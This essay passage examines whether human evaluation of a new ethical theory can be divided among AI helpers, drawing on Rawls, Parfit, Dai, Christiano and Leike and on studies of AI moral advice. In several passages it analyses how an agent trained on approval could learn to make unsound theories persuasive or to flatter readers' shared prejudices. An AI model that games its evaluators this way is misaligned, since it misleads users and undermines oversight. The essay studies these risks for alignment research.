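In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described a method for handling such conflicts and called its goal reflective equilibrium. People start with their considered judgements, the ones they make calmly and with nothing to gain from the answer, and look for principles that account for them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, they may revise either one, and they continue until the two fit. In the fuller version, they also consider rival theories and the arguments for them.

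Derek Parfit's work on population ethics in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shows why this judgement is hard to divide into parts. We can compare three possible populations whose members all have lives worth living. The wellbeing numbers are only illustrative.

| Population | Members and their wellbeing | Average wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 100 | 100 |
| A+ | The same 10 billion at 100, plus another 10 billion at 40 | 70 |
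| B | 20 billion people at 75 | 75 |

Many people find three judgements plausible:

- A+ is no worse than A, because it only adds people who are glad to be alive.
- B is better than A+, because it has more wellbeing in total, a higher average and no inequality.
- B is worse than A, because everyone in A has a much better life.

These three judgements can't all be true. If A is better than B, and B is better than A+, then A is better than A+, which contradicts the judgement that A+ is no worse than A. Repeating the step from A to B leads towards what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that some enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than A.

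A helper can confirm in minutes that a theory contradicts a judgement about a case, but which one to give up depends on how much the user trusts each and on which other theories would remain. Suppose a user is 30% confident in the theory and 90% confident in the judgement, and initially treats the two as independent. If a helper then shows that they can't both be true, the user's confidence should fall to about 4% in the theory and 86% in the judgement. If other arguments had already made the user 90% confident in the theory, the same contradiction should reduce confidence in each to about 47%. A rubric written beforehand therefore can't give a fixed weight to a conflict with a particular case.

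Counting the judgements that conflict with a theory isn't enough either, because they may not be independent. Suppose someone is 90% confident in a theory and 90% confident in each of three judgements that contradict it. Their confidence in the theory should drop below 1% if the judgements are independent, but only to 47% if all three come from one religious teaching and are right or wrong together. The user has to know where the judgements came from, just as someone assessing an AI system's safety has to know which studies share an assumption.

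The evaluation could still be divided. A helper that has read everything could list the smallest sets of revisions that would remove the contradictions, and the user could choose between them. If the choice changed the user's view of another case, the helpers could report again. But the user's view of the whole theory would keep changing the verdicts on its parts, and two users who start with different judgements might not reach the same conclusions.

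Some judgements are also much firmer than others. Rawls considered it settled that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, and thought any acceptable theory had to agree. Users can reject many bad theories by checking them against such judgements. This test is risky because people in 1789 felt just as sure of some judgements that most of their descendants have abandoned.

### Questions nobody has thought to ask

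A new theory can also change which questions belong on a reviewer's checklist. Parfit imagined a community that uses up its natural resources and leaves a lower standard of living for later centuries. The policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so eventually no one alive would have existed under a more careful policy. If their lives are worth living, the policy has made none of them worse off. A reviewer who checks only whether the policy harms anyone would approve it, although most people feel that something has gone wrong. Someone first has to see that the checklist needs a question about people who might have existed instead.

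Philosophers also drop criteria for judging theories. Parfit wanted a theory that avoided the repugnant conclusion, and a list of criteria from the 1980s might well have required this. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), 29 researchers, including several leading figures in population ethics, agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies that conclusion. A system trained for decades on such a list would have learned to avoid theories that these experts no longer rule out.

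A critic could point out a missing question, but the user may not see why it matters. Unlike the people who assessed the first refrigerants, who lacked a fact, a reader of a new ethical theory may lack a concept. The critic's objection will sound irrelevant or empty until the reader learns that concept.

Judging whether a concept is new takes more than a literature search, because an author can rename an old idea or coin a term that means nothing. Helpers could also test whether people who learn the term apply it to new cases in the same way, whether it separates cases that older terms treat alike, and whether any of the theory's conclusions would fail without it. Parfit's problem about possible people would do well on these tests, but so would the signs of the zodiac, which people can assign consistently and which astrologers need for their predictions. The tests can expose an empty term,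 but a theory whose concepts pass them may still be false.

People can learn a concept without accepting the theory that introduced it. In a 2020 survey, about three in ten philosophers accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the family of theories that includes Bentham's, though nearly all would have understood it. So a judge's lack of concepts need not be permanent, provided that someone can teach the concepts without also persuading the judge to accept the theory.

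A reward model has a similar difficulty. Leike and colleagues note that machine-learning models usually give meaningful predictions only on inputs similar to their training data, and a new ethical theory is meant to be unlike earlier ones. They suggest that a system could detect unfamiliar inputs and refer them to a person, but the person may be equally unprepared to judge a new ethical theory. They also describe their method as agnostic about ethics, as long as the user supplies enough feedback. That is reasonable for an agent that has to learn the values its user already has, but it doesn't help the user judge an argument for changing those values.

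### No result to wait for

Parts of an ethical theory can have testable consequences. Bentham made claims about which punishments deter crime, and researchers can test them by comparing crime rates under different laws. But no such study can show that happiness is what ultimately matters.

Waiting to see how a society fares under the theory doesn't help much, because people need moral standards to judge whether it is faring well. If the theory has changed those standards, its followers will probably approve of the result whether or not the theory is true. A survey could show that readers' values had changed, but not whether the change was in the right direction, which Leike did not know how to evaluate.

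### Dai, Christiano and Leike on philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, thinks the difficulty affects philosophy in general. People can do philosophy, but he thinks they understand what they are doing much less well than in mathematics or science, and may not recognise a correct answer when they have one. He therefore expects AI to help moral philosophy later than most other fields.

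In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai compares philosophy to a debate with no fixed number of rounds. A proof settles a mathematical dispute, perhaps after a round or two of finding and repairing mistakes, but a philosophical argument can always meet a new counterargument. He also compares philosophy to a computer that may keep revising its answer. It might already have reached the right one, but an observer can't tell whether another revision is coming. The theorems about debate require the argument to end in statements that a person can settle, and on Dai's account philosophy may not have any. A commenter on the essay called philosophy "weakly verifiable argumentation" for the same reason.

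Dai also distinguishes between how philosophers propose arguments, how they evaluate them, and how the arguments they have met change the way they do both. A model might learn to imitate their evaluations, and developers could then search for arguments that it rates highly. He allows that this could work but sees no basis for confidence in it, because no training data can record the changes in how people think. The missing data matter a great deal for a new ethical theory, which may be right only by standards that its readers acquire from studying it.

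Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was more hopeful in the discussion of *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019). He thought careful overseers could first build an AI system that accepts correction and then work on philosophy with its help. Dai objected that the system's questions might distort the overseers' values. He also thought a system could do little to explain what makes philosophy good unless people had already made progress on that question. Shah saw no argument for that claim. He suggested that people are only just capable of philosophy, so AI systems might have more room to improve on them there than in technology, though he called his intuitions fragile.

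Paul Christiano, who devised iterated amplification, gave Dai a different answer. He expected philosophical mistakes to do only modest damage over the next century's worth of thinking, however quickly AI systems did it, and thought Dai overestimated how much more AI would help other fields than philosophy. He held neither opinion firmly, but was much more confident that people should treat understanding philosophy and controlling AI systems as separate problems. He left Dai's account of philosophy largely unchallenged and argued that developers can make progress without resolving it.

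Leike conceded that philosophy is often much harder to evaluate than technical research, and he was not sure that evaluating it is always easier than producing it. He found it easier to imagine an AI-written manifesto being persuasive and hard to refute than a false claim about mathematics or data. But he doubted that preventing the worst outcomes from misaligned AI would require solving many new philosophical problems. He thought much of decision theory and game theory was a matter of making systems more capable, and that people could postpone the question of which beings matter morally.

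His method assumes that judging is easier than producing, so this concession means the method may not cover some philosophy. That matters little for his purpose of automating AI alignment research if few urgent tasks depend on new philosophy. It matters more for the claim that the method covers any kind of task people do. Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* also discusses the common suspicion that alignment is partly a philosophical problem, and perhaps especially an ethical one. If so, researchers could not so easily separate alignment from philosophy.

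In the same discussions, Leike said that when people judge alignment proposals, avoiding bad ones matters far more than accepting every good one, since a system can always generate more. This works if judges reject good proposals at random. If they reject every ethical theory that contradicts a prejudice they share, more attempts won't help, and the system will learn to write theories that agree with the prejudice.

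*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* sets out a view more favourable to dividing the evaluation. Williamson, an Oxford philosopher, regards philosophy as a science, though not a natural one, much like mathematics. He has argued elsewhere that philosophers should choose theories as scientists do, by their simplicity, explanatory power and fit with the evidence. Helpers could report on each of these. In ethics, though, much of the evidence is moral judgements about cases, and a helper who checked Bentham's theory against the judgements of 1789 would have counted a prejudice as evidence.

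### How people rate moral advice from AI systems

People already find AI systems' moral reasoning impressive. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion, Mondal and colleagues asked Americans to rate the advice that OpenAI's GPT-4o and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gave on the same ethical dilemmas. Appiah's advice came from "The Ethicist", his *New York Times* column. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

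The study measured how good the advice seemed. The researchers had no independent record of the right answers, so a high rating for correctness means only that people agreed with the advice or found it convincing. In an earlier experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and people's judgements moved towards whichever advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. They also underestimated its influence. If the question has a right answer, the advice must have moved some of them away from it.

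Persuasiveness can still be weak evidence of soundness if sound arguments persuade people more often than unsound ones do. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 new theories are sound, and readers accept 80% of the sound ones but only 5% of the rest. They will accept about 58 theories, of which eight (14%) are sound. If an agent trained on their approval learns to make 40% of the unsound theories convincing, they will accept 404, of which eight (2%) are sound. Readers still accept 80% of the sound theories, but their approval now raises the chance that a theory is sound only from 1% to 2%.

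*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) judges models' moral reasoning against specific criteria rather than by overall impression. Experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, such as whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations and weighs them against each other. Models' results on mathematics, coding and science tests did not predict how well they met these criteria. The benchmark also tests whether models can reason within five established ethical frameworks. This is good evidence that experts can break the evaluation of moral reasoning into parts when they know the framework, but they could not have written criteria for a framework that nobody had yet proposed.

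### A theory inside a novel

An agent that writes a novel to set out its theory can win readers over in other ways. In Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* (1957), the most inventive industrialists go on strike and the economy collapses. The story makes Rand's defence of self-interest vivid, but the economy collapses because she wrote it that way. An author can also have a foolish character raise every objection, or make the heroine so likeable that readers overlook flaws in her reasoning.

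Fiction can still contribute to an argument. Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973) describes a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. Readers who find the bargain intolerable have a reason to doubt that total happiness is all that matters. Although Omelas is invented, it can count against a principle that is meant to cover every possible case. But a story in which people follow a principle and do well doesn't show that following it would turn out well in reality.

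A helper could use this distinction by restating the theory in plain prose, listing the plot events that make it look good, and asking whether there is any reason to expect them outside the book. Martha Nussbaum argues in *Love's Knowledge* (1990) that a plain restatement would sometimes lose part of the theory, because certain views about how to live need a novel's attention to particular people and situations. If she is right, the restatement can be weaker than the original view.

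As another check, the user can have an equally skilled agent write a novel for the opposite theory, then give the two novels to different groups of readers. If both groups come to agree with the book they read, their agreement reflects the writing more than the merits of either theory. The check can warn the user that readers are easy to persuade, but it can't show which theory is true.

The user also has to judge the theory separately from the novel. Readers respond to a moving scene more readily than to a gap in an argument, so an agent rewarded for their overall enjoyment would gain more by improving the scene than by fixing the gap. Some changes would improve one but harm the other. For example, if the heroine never doubts her decision to abandon her family, her certainty may make the ending more powerful but hide the premise that most needs a defence.

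Some of these difficulties come from dividing the evaluation, and would disappear if one careful person had plenty of time to read the whole book.

| Difficulty | Would that reader still have it? |
|---|---|
| The heroine's choices make sense only in light of the theory | No |
| Principles and judgements about cases have to change together | Partly: the reader can revise both, but another reader might revise them differently |
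| The theory depends on an unfamiliar concept | Only until the reader has learned it |
| Good writing makes a weak argument convincing | Yes, perhaps more than someone who saw only a plain restatement |
| Readers share a moral error | Yes |
| No later event can settle whether the theory is right | Yes |

Dividing the evaluation may even protect the user from being charmed by a theory, since its premises are easier to doubt when read separately. Shared moral error and the lack of any later test would be problems for every method that trains a system on human approval, whether people judge the parts or the whole. Most of Bentham's contemporaries would probably have rejected what he wrote about sex between men even if they had spent a year reading all his manuscripts themselves, without helpers.
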